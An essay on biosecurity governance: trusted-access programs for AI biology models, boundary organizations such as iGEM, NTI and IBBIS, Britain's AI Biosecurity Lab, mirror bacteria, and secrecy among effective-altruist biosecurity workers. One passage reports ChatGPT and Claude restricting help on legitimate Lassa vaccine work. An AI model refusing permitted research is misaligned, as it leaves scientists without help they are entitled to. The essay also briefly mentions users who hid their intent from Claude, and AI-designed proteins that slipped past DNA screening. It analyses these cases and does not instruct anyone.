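AI companies have mainly responded to these complaints with trusted access, in which they check who a customer is and then relax some safeguards. The Irish Times reported that Dario Amodei has said AI companies can build on drug companies' existing safety procedures. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals several Claude models with looser rules for biology.

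OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for example, requires anyone applying on an organization's behalf to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for it. The research must fit the organization's mission, and the organization may use the model only for the work it described. Applicants must also answer questions about channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse. OpenAI can end access whenever it thinks safety requires it, and most customers must cover the cost if someone sues over a breach of the terms.

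OpenAI has a separate program for GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research that it launched in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that applicants had to have strong security and be doing legitimate research to improve human health. At first, only American business customers could qualify, according to Heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, which listed Amgen and Moderna among the early partners.

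In May OpenAI widened access to its life sciences AI model for work on pandemic preparedness. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reported that access would include federal agencies and vetted outside developers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, the company pays the developers' access costs. This removes one obstacle for small groups, but they must still be vetted.

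These checks can establish who someone is and where they work, but reveal much less about what they intend. The users Anthropic cut off in 2026 were working scientists. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which could have had a legitimate purpose. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the company acted because the research was sensitive and the users had tried to conceal what they were doing.

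Account verification would at least have made concealment harder, but a scientist with a respectable employer and a harmful plan might still pass the checks. Leong reported that Anthropic shared its findings with industry partners, so an honest scientist wrongly suspected by one company could also come under suspicion at others. It is unclear how much the partners learned about individuals.

### Who is left out

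Requirements such as insider-risk controls suit a drug company better than a small university laboratory. An independent scientist has no institution to vouch for them. A Nigerian laboratory could not have used GPT-Rosalind when it launched, no matter how good the laboratory's safety record was.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist described trying to answer the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, which had resurged in the country. The scientist wanted to use the genomes of local strains to choose vaccine targets. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help, but DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, gave much more, and the scientist went on to design vaccine components that were ready for laboratory testing.

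The scientist supported safeguards but asked whether they had reduced the danger or only sent a user to a different company. A refusal achieves little if the other company's chatbot is equally capable. If that chatbot is less capable, the refusal may still slow an attacker, but it also leaves honest scientists with worse help. One person's account doesn't show how often such refusals happen. The fairness objection still holds, because researchers in poorer countries often study the pathogens that set off the filters, and their neighbors catch the diseases.

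Guerra told RAND that the goal should be to define legitimate users precisely and give them the most powerful tools. Large companies are the easiest users to verify, but they are not the only legitimate ones. An AI company could also accept a national health agency's confirmation that the agency had asked a laboratory to do the work, along with evidence that the laboratory can do it safely.

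## Organizations that mediate between the communities

A health agency that vouched for a laboratory would be a go-between, because an AI company usually can't judge a distant laboratory's work for itself. Some organizations mediate in this way all the time. David Guston, an American political scientist, called them "boundary organizations" in 1999, after studying the office that helps NIH scientists patent and license their discoveries. The office's patents and licenses satisfied both politicians, who wanted proof that research money was producing something useful, and scientists, who wanted credit for their work without much interference.

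In a 2001 article, Guston set out the conditions for such a body to work. People from both sides take part, along with professional mediators. The organization produces things that each side can use for its own purposes, such as a patent or an agreed standard. It also answers separately to each side. Guston thought it could stay stable without being independent, because it needs the support of both sides and so neither can take it over without driving the other away.

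Guston wrote about two communities, science and politics, but more than two handle biological risk information. Some of the organizations that mediate between them answer mainly to one community or to their funders.

### The FBI and amateur biologists

*The FBI and biohackers* (Wolinsky, 2016) traces how the FBI tried a friendlier approach to people who do biology outside universities and companies after the case of Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York. In 2004 Kurtz called for help when his wife died in her sleep. Emergency workers noticed the laboratory equipment he used in his art, and federal agents searched his home for signs of bioterrorism. His bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge dismissed the case in 2008.

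Many of these people belonged to the DIYbio (do-it-yourself biology) network. *A Feral Science?* describes them as nonprofessionals who experimented with genetic engineering in garages and kitchens, without the controls of a university or company, which is why the FBI saw them as a potential threat. Calling them amateurs is a little misleading, because the members included graduate students, graduate school dropouts and disillusioned professional researchers (Tocchetti, 2014, *How did DNA become hackable and biology personal?*).

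The FBI invited amateur biologists to meetings, and in 2009 it helped sponsor the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), in which student teams build organisms with new abilities. The FBI's best-known representative in this outreach was Edward You, a trained biochemist who spent more than 20 years at the bureau, according to *Edward You Protected America From Bioterror* in Issues in Science and Technology.

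Sara Tocchetti and Sara Angeli Aguiton studied this relationship in "Is an FBI Agent a DIY Biologist Like Any Other?" (2015). The FBI couldn't inspect every garage, but it gained contacts who might tell an agent about suspicious behavior. In return, it had to stop approaching the amateurs mainly as suspects. The amateurs gained respectability and some protection from being treated as Kurtz had been, but they accepted that their hobby was a security concern and took on some of the work of watching for misuse.

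The exchange was unequal because the amateurs could not see what the FBI did with the information they shared. O'Reilly's *DIYbio and the “New FBI”* describes a three-day meeting in Walnut Creek, California, in 2012, where agents said they belonged to a "new FBI" that wanted to get to know people instead of breaking down doors as the old bureau had. The new FBI was also an intelligence organization that collected information and sorted it by the threats it expected. Amateurs who spoke openly at such a meeting were giving information to an agency that shares its own on a need-to-know basis.

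The outreach program did not meet Guston's conditions for a boundary organization. Edward You could talk to biologists as a colleague, but he and the program answered to the FBI. *A View from the CT Foxhole*, CTC's interview with him, describes the program's purpose as helping the government identify, assess and respond to biological threats. The biologists could refuse to cooperate but had no say in how the program was run.

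The program did lead to some useful work. In Upworthy Science's *Meet the Scientists on the Frontlines of Protecting Humanity*, the synthetic biologist Jean Peccoud said he grew more interested in security after a meeting with the FBI. When HHS published guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, he had a student team turn it into software and kept the FBI informed.

The outreach's effect on safety is harder to judge. Nobody has published a case in which it stopped a biological attack, but attacks are so rare that this would probably be true even if the outreach worked. The danger may also have been small to begin with. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* argues that people overstated how advanced the amateurs' experiments were, and that the members doing sophisticated work tended to be trained biologists. Some community laboratories already had strict rules. At BioCurious, in Silicon Valley,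 even experienced scientists had to take a safety course, and a committee could reject a proposed experiment.

The FBI's approach also worked less well in Europe, where Wolinsky found that biohackers remained skeptical of American law enforcement. *Make your own laboratory* reports that amateur biologists in Germany have little or no contact with regulators, though some think they should invite officials to visit. Their openness to visits suggests that European amateurs objected more to the FBI's involvement than to oversight itself.

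### What iGEM can require of students

iGEM fits Guston's description better. A nonprofit foundation runs it, student teams pay to enter, and companies and government agencies have helped sponsor it. A speaker in a broadcast by WFSU (2013) recalled 200 to 300 participants sitting through two or three hours of biosecurity briefings from the FBI, HHS and the United Nations on a Saturday night, one of them Halloween.

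Students want to compete in iGEM, so the competition can influence them with more than lectures. *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* explains that iGEM requires its leaders and judges to review each team's materials and planned experiments. The competition's Safety and Security Committee looks further into any concerns, and a commercial partner screens projects for hazards. Security specialists therefore see a project while the students can still change it, which is what Smith and Sandbrink wanted for professional research.

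Diggans and Leproust credit the competition with teaching thousands of young scientists about security. They did not run it, but both work for a company that sells DNA in the same field. Attendance does not show that students later behave differently. A better test would be to ask former participants, and similar biologists who never took part, the questions that Greene and colleagues asked, such as how often they consider the risk of releasing harmful information.

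A few people have worked for more than one of these organizations. Piers Millett gave briefings at iGEM for the United Nations, later worked on the competition's safety program, and was executive director of IBBIS when he gave evidence to a UK Parliament committee. He also co-wrote the 2018 paper on information hazards, and his slides about iGEM link to it and repeat its advice to be cautious about uncertain hazards. Tessa Alexanian, who helped write the advice for newcomers to biosecurity, also served on iGEM's safety committee, according to SynBioBeta's *Tessa Alexanian*, and later joined IBBIS. Such people can explain one community to another, but when iGEM and IBBIS give the same advice, it may be partly because the same people wrote it.

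### NTI's forum and its shared message

NTI runs the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together AI developers from companies and universities, life scientists, biosecurity experts and government representatives. Hayley Severance, a deputy vice president at NTI, calls its method "collective advocacy". She argues that policymakers will be more confident about acting if they hear the same message from people whose interests seem to conflict. One of the forum's first tasks was to draft a joint statement on the most serious risks where AI and biology meet.

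A joint statement can be useful to all the members, which is one of Guston's conditions, but it is weaker evidence than it may appear to an official. If an AI developer, a virologist and a security specialist had each named the same danger independently, their agreement would be good evidence of that danger. A statement they drafted together mainly shows what all of them were willing to sign. The forum also has no obvious way to be accountable to life scientists in general, since NTI convenes it and its members don't represent their professions.

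Severance also recommends exercises in which officials act out a fictional crisis. NTI ran one at the Munich Security Conference and uses simulated newscasts to make the scenarios feel real. She rules out scare tactics, but officials cannot judge how likely a scenario is from how vivid it is. Nobody outside NTI appears to have measured whether the forum or the exercises changed a policy or a company's decision to release a model.

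NTI's work on DNA screening is easier to check because it produced software. NTI worked with companies in the industry to develop the Common Mechanism, a free, open-source program that DNA providers can use to screen orders. Severance hoped that showing regulators a free tool would answer the complaint that screening costs too much. IBBIS, which NTI set up as a separate organization in 2024, now maintains the program.

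### Who may see Microsoft's protein data?

In October 2025 *Science* published a Microsoft-led study of a weakness in DNA screening, which looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AI design tools can change much of a protein's sequence while largely preserving its predicted shape and perhaps its function. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues used such tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and found that the four screening programs they tested missed many of them.

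The researchers handled the problem much as computer-security researchers handle a software flaw. They privately told governments and DNA companies about it, and developers of the screening programs worked on fixes before the study came out. After the fixes, the programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would be dangerous.

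*Science* normally expects authors to make their data available to readers. Because these data included sequences that might still get past outdated screening software, the journal agreed to let IBBIS control access to them. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and why they want the data. Reviewers then decide whether to approve them, and the conditions are stricter for more hazardous material. Microsoft provided money to keep the system running.

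Officials could not organize this arrangement for the H5N1 papers in 2012, when no agency would agree to distribute the missing details. IBBIS made it possible for the journal to publish the study while withholding the details that worried security specialists. Even people who had favored openness accepted this, including James Diggans, a co-author of the study who had argued in 2019 for a public database of dangerous sequences.

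But the arrangement has a weakness by Guston's standard. Alexanian, of IBBIS, co-wrote the study, so a skeptic who wants to recheck the results must apply to an organization that helped produce them. Microsoft led the study and also paid for the access system. Scientists outside the group need a way to find out whether IBBIS would refuse a critic, though neither fact suggests that it would. IBBIS could publish how many people apply, how many it refuses and how long they wait. Biologists have criticized NIH's controls on human genetic data on these same points.

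The study is the strongest evidence that IBBIS does something the communities could not easily do separately. The journal accepted IBBIS's role, and the research led companies to improve their screening. But this is only one dataset, and unlike the WHO with H5N1, IBBIS did not have to deal with countries that had supplied the samples and expected a share of the results.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

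On October 24, 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, a much larger organization. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will contribute £100 million and AI companies up to £200 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will collaborate on research.

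Up to two-thirds of the announced value comes from companies, and little or none of that is cash. Credits can pay for a model to analyze a million genomes but not for a microbiologist's salary. The companies also set the prices of their models, so £100 million in credits may cost a company much less than £100 million. If most of the laboratory's computing budget can be spent only on two companies' models, its scientists will have a strong reason to use those models even when another would suit their work better.

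The laboratory's first tasks are to help detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times reported that the laboratory will also try to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the Cabinet Office did not list testing AI models among the first tasks. The AI Security Institute already tests models and received a further £120 million in the same announcement, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

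A laboratory that designs vaccines can accept an AI company's help without much conflict of interest, but it would find it much harder to judge whether that company's model was safe to release. Rishi Sunak announced the AI Security Institute as prime minister in November 2023, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In a speech the month before, he had argued against relying on AI companies to "mark their own homework". A laboratory that depended on credits from those companies would only partly avoid this problem.

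The Cabinet Office calls the laboratory an "independent, non-profit organisation". Its public partners include the UK Health Security Agency and the government's defense laboratory. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a billion-pound investment in centers that the state owns and operates. The new laboratory should be freer than these centers to hire quickly and work with companies, but it may be harder for Parliament to hold to account.

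In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) sees the laboratory as part of a wider strategy of creating AI institutions outside government departments. He quotes Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who now leads international affairs at Anthropic, praising the plan on the company's behalf. Guston would not object to a mediator who knows both sides, but would want to know whom the laboratory answers to.

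The laboratory is too new to have achieved anything, and nobody has announced who will appoint its director, whether the companies will have seats on its board, or whether its scientists may publish results that embarrass a donor. A scientific advisory committee will include people from universities, industry and charities, but the government has not named them, and advisers usually can't overrule a board. Britain's defense scientists may also want to keep some findings secret from the companies whose models produced them.

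### Agreement about mirror life

The communities have come closest to agreeing about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things could have been built in the opposite form, like a left hand and a right hand, and a mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. All known life makes its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which are useful as possible drugs because the body's enzymes, whose shapes fit ordinary molecules, break them down slowly.

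Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and several colleagues had a US government grant to explore making mirror cells. The mismatch between a mirror bacterium's molecules and human ones made infection seem unlikely, but it could also protect the bacterium. Immune systems recognize many bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, and cells have to cut up a bacterium's proteins before they can start some of the most important immune responses. If these steps failed, the bacterium might multiply unchecked. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably not infect it.

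A mirror bacterium would still need food, and much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and some bacteria can live on them. A mirror bacterium that did so might spread through people, animals and crops.

Biosecurity researchers, some funded by Open Philanthropy, first discussed this danger privately with biologists who understood the research. The group gradually brought in immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists, many of whom were skeptical at first. Talking privately let the group check the idea without raising a false alarm or drawing attention to a real weapon. Its members had the expertise to find mistakes in the idea, unlike the newcomers Bakerlee and Alexanian were advising.

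In December 2024, 38 scientists published their concerns about mirror bacteria in *Science* and released a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included Adamala, David Relman, Thomas Inglesby, Kevin Esvelt and two Nobel laureates. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders should not pay for attempts.

Publishing made sense because the people most likely to build a mirror bacterium were well-meaning scientists, who would not stop unless they knew why. It also added little risk in the short term. The scientists who published the warning thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a great deal of money and skill, so an attacker who read the paper could not soon act on it. In the terms of Bakerlee and Alexanian's example, disclosure added years of exposure when the risk was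 close to zero, and gave governments those years to respond. Publishing might still interest a future weapons program in the idea, a risk that any public warning carries.

Some biologists objected. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin doubted the danger and compared restrictions now to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that people were confusing useful molecules with a distant, hypothetical mirror organism. He feared that broad limits would stop medically valuable research. The 38 scientists had not asked for a ban on mirror molecules, but nervous funders might not distinguish the molecules from the organism.

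The warning nevertheless changed what people did. Adamala gave up trying to make a mirror cell. In 2025, participants at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar called for nobody to create mirror life, a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium, and scientists held further meetings in Paris and Manchester. The American policy of July 2026 included mirror organisms in its restrictions on federal funding. Adamala's decision and the change in government rules are better signs of influence than a mediator's account of its own meetings.

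They are not evidence that the danger is as great as the 38 scientists fear. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one, so their case depends on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria and on experiments with separate mirror molecules.

Agreement was also easier to reach than in the dispute over gain-of-function research. Few laboratories were trying to build a mirror cell, and some of the scientists who would have built one helped write the warning. In the gain-of-function dispute, virologists were defending experiments they were already doing against critics, most of whom did not do such work.

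Biologists now disagree about where research toward mirror life should stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, could make mirror-image drugs much more cheaply, but it would also be a large step toward a living mirror cell. Zhu and other chemists have a professional interest in such tools, as virologists have in their experiments. A rule against making a whole mirror organism would barely affect their research, but extending it to the ribosome would stop work they want to do.

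## Effects on recruitment and credibility

The immunologists and ecologists who joined the private discussions of mirror bacteria could examine the whole argument before deciding whether to believe it. People entering biosecurity often hear only that engineered pathogens could threaten humanity and that the reasons are too dangerous to explain. Crawford and colleagues complained that anyone in the EA movement who was not already an expert was told to stay away from the subject. Such caution may prevent a leak, but it may also deter recruits and make outsiders doubt the field's warnings.

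### What eleven experts said about secrecy

Anonymous interviews by 80,000 Hours are the fullest account of how this affects people in the field. The organization spoke to more than a dozen policymakers, grantmakers and researchers, all at least mid-career, and published eleven answers about information hazards.

By a rough count, four of the eleven wanted the field to be more open and two stressed restraint. The other five wanted some of both or gave practical advice about what to share with whom. One of these was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it, but also thought the fear of information hazards had caused unpleasant side effects among effective altruists.

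Two of the four who wanted more openness described how secrecy affects newcomers. One, the expert who had struggled to learn what problem the field was trying to solve, said that people become resentful and sometimes ridicule the field when nobody will tell them why they cannot do work they care about. This expert had also met many early-career researchers outside the movement who worried about misuse of their own work and were delighted to find someone studying the problem. They had not known that anyone was, or did not know the right people to get in. If this is common, the field is losing trained scientists who already share its concerns.

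The other expert said that working without a detailed account of the danger demoralizes people and contributes to many of their psychological difficulties, and that it creates stronger status hierarchies than in the movement's other causes. The expert thought a few people had used concern about information hazards to gain a great deal of power. The expert liked most of them, but didn't trust them on subjects where others couldn't follow their reasoning, having seen them make too many mistakes on more open subjects.

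That is the most serious accusation in the interviews, and only one expert made it, without names or examples. The mechanism is plausible, since people who can't see a threat model have to judge its author by reputation. The same expert still keeps other people's secrets, to be cooperative and trustworthy. A rule of silence can therefore last even among people who think it does harm, because others may stop sharing information with anyone who breaks it.

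Several experts worried about credibility. One who favored openness disliked exotic stories about a garage-built weapon that could kill a billion people. The expert said such stories might attract violent people, whereas an honest account of the cost, the delays and the likelihood of getting caught would put them off. After scientists synthesized horsepox, a relative of smallpox, another expert publicized the risks because governments were not paying enough attention, but warned that alarmist language was counterproductive.

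One expert on the cautious side warned that people who clumsily describe frightening and seemingly outlandish scenarios can lose credibility that is hard to regain. Before sharing something sensitive, this expert asks whether it is needed to prompt action, and whether the listener can act on it and be discreet. An advocate can therefore lose a legislator's trust by describing a danger too vividly. Biologists are better able to check a detailed scenario for errors, and an advocate can lose their trust by refusing to explain the danger.

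These interviews can't show how common any of the views are. 80,000 Hours chose established people, so it did not hear from those whom secrecy would have harmed most, the people who had given up on the field or never got in. The interviews took place almost a year before publication, and some of the experts may have changed their minds since. Anonymity probably made the experts more candid, but it also prevents readers from checking whether a complaint reflects a personal quarrel.

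### A short list of approved ideas

In 2023 a researcher funded by Open Philanthropy posted a long complaint online about how effective altruists handle information hazards. The researcher wrote that Open Philanthropy effectively controlled all the movement's efforts to recruit people into biosecurity, and that its staff were especially cautious and too busy to explain their reasoning to everyone who wanted to learn it. As a result, the researcher argued, junior people adopted senior people's conclusions without understanding the reasons.

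A colleague who read a draft said that some junior people fixated on a "gospel" of a few projects that seemed approved and safe to think about. People had asked this colleague too many times whether they would work on protective equipment or on ultraviolet light, which can kill airborne germs indoors. Even some experienced people seemed reluctant to look for other defenses.

One of those two projects, germicidal ultraviolet light, has since lost favor. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) lists protective equipment among its priorities in its *Request for Proposals* (2026), but lists ultraviolet light among the areas it is much less likely to fund. Someone who had chosen ultraviolet light because it was on the approved list would have had little basis for predicting this change or arguing that it was a mistake.

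One reader of the complaint had chosen to work on ultraviolet light partly because it raised few information hazards. This reader wondered whether a more sensitive project would have done more good, and pointed out that people who can't publish their work have less to show an employer. Secrecy therefore makes sensitive work a worse start to a career. Defenders of caution may be glad that beginners choose safe topics, but somebody has to do the sensitive work too.

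Tessa Alexanian, who had helped write the guidance for newcomers, encouraged the researcher to post the complaint. She said people she respected might criticize the guidance either for encouraging too much deference or for drawing attention to hazards by warning about them. Her co-author, Chris Bakerlee, is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, so a newcomer who disputes the guidance may be arguing with a possible funder. That could discourage criticism, although this researcher had Open Philanthropy funding and still published the complaint.

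A grantmaker at another foundation replied that much of the field's opacity had nothing to do with information hazards and existed because explaining decisions takes time, may upset donors and can cause bad publicity. Gregory Lewis had earlier made a similar point about political reasons for discretion. If they are right, funders could explain many of their choices without revealing anything dangerous.

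### What skeptics could not find out

Another reader ran a group that introduced people to effective altruism. Its members, including biologists and engineers who might have been good at biosecurity, easily thought of reasons a pandemic would not wipe out humanity and then chose other causes. The organizer could not answer them, having never seen the threat models that worried professionals. The organizer could ask members to defer to the experts, but preferred to give them an explanation that was safe to make public, if anyone could write one.

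One person with experience in the field doubted that anyone could convince a determined skeptic that a pandemic could cause human extinction. An account detailed enough to do so might be too dangerous to publish. But the same person said that the distinction between extinction and a lesser catastrophe matters mainly to effective altruists choosing a cause. A health ministry, for example, can prepare for a pandemic that could kill millions without proof that one could kill everyone.

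Thorstad, the philosopher who criticized Ord's estimate, did need the details, because he was assessing the claim about extinction itself. He wrote that when he asked senior effective altruists, some of them in biosecurity, exactly what the risk was supposed to be, they told him the details were an information hazard. They refused his suggestion to take their concerns to a leading health agency, or even the CIA, for an independent evaluation. One said they understood why he could not believe them without a detailed argument, and that they could accept his disbelief.

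This account gives only one side of a private conversation, but nothing in it is implausible. Refusing to tell Thorstad was defensible because he wanted to assess the argument in public, but it is much harder to defend keeping it from the CIA, which keeps secrets professionally and can consult biologists. Those who refused may have feared that any government that saw the idea would pursue it. But refusing both means that only people who already believe in the danger examine the argument for it.

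The organizer would have an easier task today because a skeptical biologist can now read the technical report on mirror bacteria and look for mistakes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity program, told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that the chance of a release of mirror bacteria being catastrophic was more than 10 percent, though probably not more than 80 percent.

That public case covers only a small part of what worries him. He put the chance of a biological catastrophe within a lifetime that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 percent. He guessed that mirror bacteria had posed a 1 to 2 percent risk of extinction, which might now be 0.25 percent because scientists had come to oppose making them. If the first estimate reflects that drop, at least three-quarters of the danger he sees comes from something else. He illustrated the rest with the Soviet weapons program,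 which is safe to discuss but does not show how likely a modern attack is.

### Making the case for protection without the details

Like Bakerlee and Alexanian, Snyder-Beattie thinks that most people can help without knowing how a particular pathogen would work, just as someone can reduce the risk of nuclear war without a background in physics. His post *The four pillars* argues that an attacker has too many options for defenders to prepare for each one, so they need protection that also works against threats nobody has thought of. The four pillars are protective equipment, protected buildings, detection and medical treatments. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* gives a physical reason to expect this protection to work. Anything that infects people must first enter their bodies, so a filter can stop a virus even if the filter's designer has never seen the virus's genome.

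Medical treatments are a partial exception. They often have to match a particular pathogen, and Snyder-Beattie agreed that people working on treatments would benefit from specialist knowledge.

The argument also does not settle how much to spend. The researcher who complained in 2023 cited powered respirators, which use a fan to blow filtered air to the wearer. At $500 each, enough for 1 percent of the world's population would cost $40 billion, and they would last only about five years. The researcher thought nobody could justify that expense without explaining why an engineered pathogen might be so much worse than COVID-19 and why ordinary masks would fail.

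Other participants replied that advocates seldom need to mention bioterrorism. Natural pandemics are reason enough for a government to stockpile basic masks, and laboratory accidents could justify developing better ones. One added that defense officials might respond more to deliberate threats, which fall more clearly within their responsibilities.

Cheaper equipment needs even less justification. Snyder-Beattie favors simple reusable respirators that filter out 99 percent of particles and can be stored for 20 years. He said that about $50 million could protect all of Norway, which is about $9 a person. At that price, covering 1 percent of the world would cost roughly $700 million, less than 2 percent of the powered-respirator figure. His $50 million estimate was offhand, and his claim that it would end pandemics in Norway assumes that people would wear the masks. Even so, a government could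 justify spending $9 a person by citing COVID-19 alone.

Advocates risk their credibility if they talk publicly only about natural outbreaks when engineered weapons are their main concern, because officials who discover this may feel misled. The researcher's mentor said that advocates who could not fully explain their proposals were making people suspicious, and that this was already causing a backlash against effective altruists in biosecurity. When a reader later asked for evidence of the backlash, Alexanian supplied links but described them as suspicion or criticism, so "backlash" was probably too strong a word. Advocates can avoid most of the problem by admitting that they also fear deliberate attacks, even if they won't describe them.

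The most cautious of the eleven interviewees would also limit who joins the discussion. This expert compared biological threats to the atomic bomb in the early 1940s, when even the possibility of such a weapon was a closely guarded secret. The interviewee said that biosecurity needs more experts but added, "I do not think it should ever be a populous movement". A few well-chosen specialists, like those who started the mirror-bacteria group, may achieve more than a crowd of enthusiasts, and they are less likely to leak information.

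But people who recruit privately tend to choose people they already know. The early-career researchers who could not find a way into the field would still be excluded. Another interviewee thought that small groups of people from very similar backgrounds were solving problems badly. A discreet group can reduce this problem by advertising its general concerns widely and explaining the sensitive parts only to people it has vetted.

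### How many people stay away

Snyder-Beattie estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. A project to supply masks in an emergency had about three full-time staff, and nobody worked full-time on distributing the disinfectant vapors he thought promising. He was trying to hire people when he made these estimates, and the total depends on whose work counts as addressing the worst cases.

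If the field is this small, secrecy is only one possible explanation. Snyder-Beattie blamed effective altruists' tendency to crowd into AI and people's assumption that somebody else is already handling a problem. Some biologists may also stay away because they have seen virologists receive death threats.

The evidence that secrecy itself drives people away is anecdotal. It comes mainly from the two interviewees, the organizer, and a professor who asked the 2023 researcher's circle how they expected to solve a problem they couldn't discuss. The professor's remark is more worrying because it came from someone sympathetic to their goals. But none of these people counted the recruits the field had lost. The evidence on the other side is no better. Snyder-Beattie said that some of the field's top people had entered through his program's career grants, which shows that newcomers can succeed under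 the present rules but not how many others gave up.

Funders could study these effects at fairly low cost. They could ask people who left or declined a fellowship why they did so. They could also randomly assign introductory groups to study either the public case about mirror bacteria or a general account of pandemics, then compare how many participants applied for biosecurity work within a year. Both versions would use only published information.

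### One funder's influence

Newcomers could disagree with senior people more safely if they had many possible funders. In 2019 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Open Philanthropy was becoming too influential. She argued that its money was drawing many of the field's experienced researchers into work on global catastrophes, which she considered "extremely unlikely". She expected natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and smaller attacks to get less attention as a result. She feared the change might be irreversible and thought the funder's influence had grown faster than scholars could assess it.

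Effective altruists discussed her article online. One, who advised philanthropists and admitted bias, said the article treated the field's resources as fixed when new money could pay for additional work. This person also argued that governments steer research too, usually with the next election in mind, and that future generations can't vote.

Another argued that low probability alone is not a good enough reason to neglect a risk. Judged by expected deaths, a disaster that would kill a billion people deserves as much attention as one that would kill a million and is a thousand times as likely. That is correct, but it requires an estimate of the probability, which Lentzos disputed. She had argued elsewhere that terrorists have neither the skill nor the motive to build biological weapons of mass destruction, and that talking about them distracts attention from governments. If the reasons for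 a higher estimate are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the money is going to the right risks.

The person who started the discussion had talked to biosecurity researchers and became convinced that one funder could strongly influence a field. The researchers were excited about the money but wary of how suddenly it had changed what they could get funding for. Some established scientists had redirected their work. The researchers accepted that extreme risks mattered, but not that these should overwhelm everything else. This account is secondhand, and the person withheld details so that others would feel able to speak freely.

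The sums have since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures, with AI safety including security and efforts to bring in new people:

| Year | Biosecurity grants | AI-safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $65 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | More than $150 million so far | On track for more than $1 billion |

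Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which biosecurity received at most 6.5 percent, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Governments spend far more on infectious disease and biodefense, so one foundation can't set the direction of the whole field, but it can have much more influence over the few dozen people who work full-time on worst-case scenarios.

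Coefficient Giving's 2026 priorities partly support Lentzos's argument. The organization says it is much less likely to fund rapid diagnostic tests and adaptable medical treatments, which would be useful in ordinary outbreaks. But the better masks, cleaner air and DNA screening it prioritizes would also help against lesser threats, so much of the money would do some good even if Lentzos is right about the extreme ones.

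The same funder also pays to recruit and train people. It funds career changes, and it lists fellowships, policy advocacy and a series of articles at a reputable news outlet among the projects it might support. *Why we’re launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* says its case for the fellowship draws particularly on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team and the network around it. A newcomer might therefore hear the same argument from a teacher, an employer and a journalist without realizing how much of it came from one team. But the fellowship's organizers published their reasons, as the 2023 researcher had wanted.

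Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its work. To move faster, it has changed its rules so a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. This helps new organizations start quickly, but it leaves fewer people to catch a mistake in the threat model behind a grant.

In the 2019 discussion, one participant suggested that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) pay for an outside analysis of its effect on the field, and another wanted a survey of leading biosecurity experts. A $500,000 study would cost about a third of 1 percent of this year's biosecurity grants. A credible study would need researchers who do not depend on Coefficient Giving for their next grant, and they may be hard to find in such a small field.
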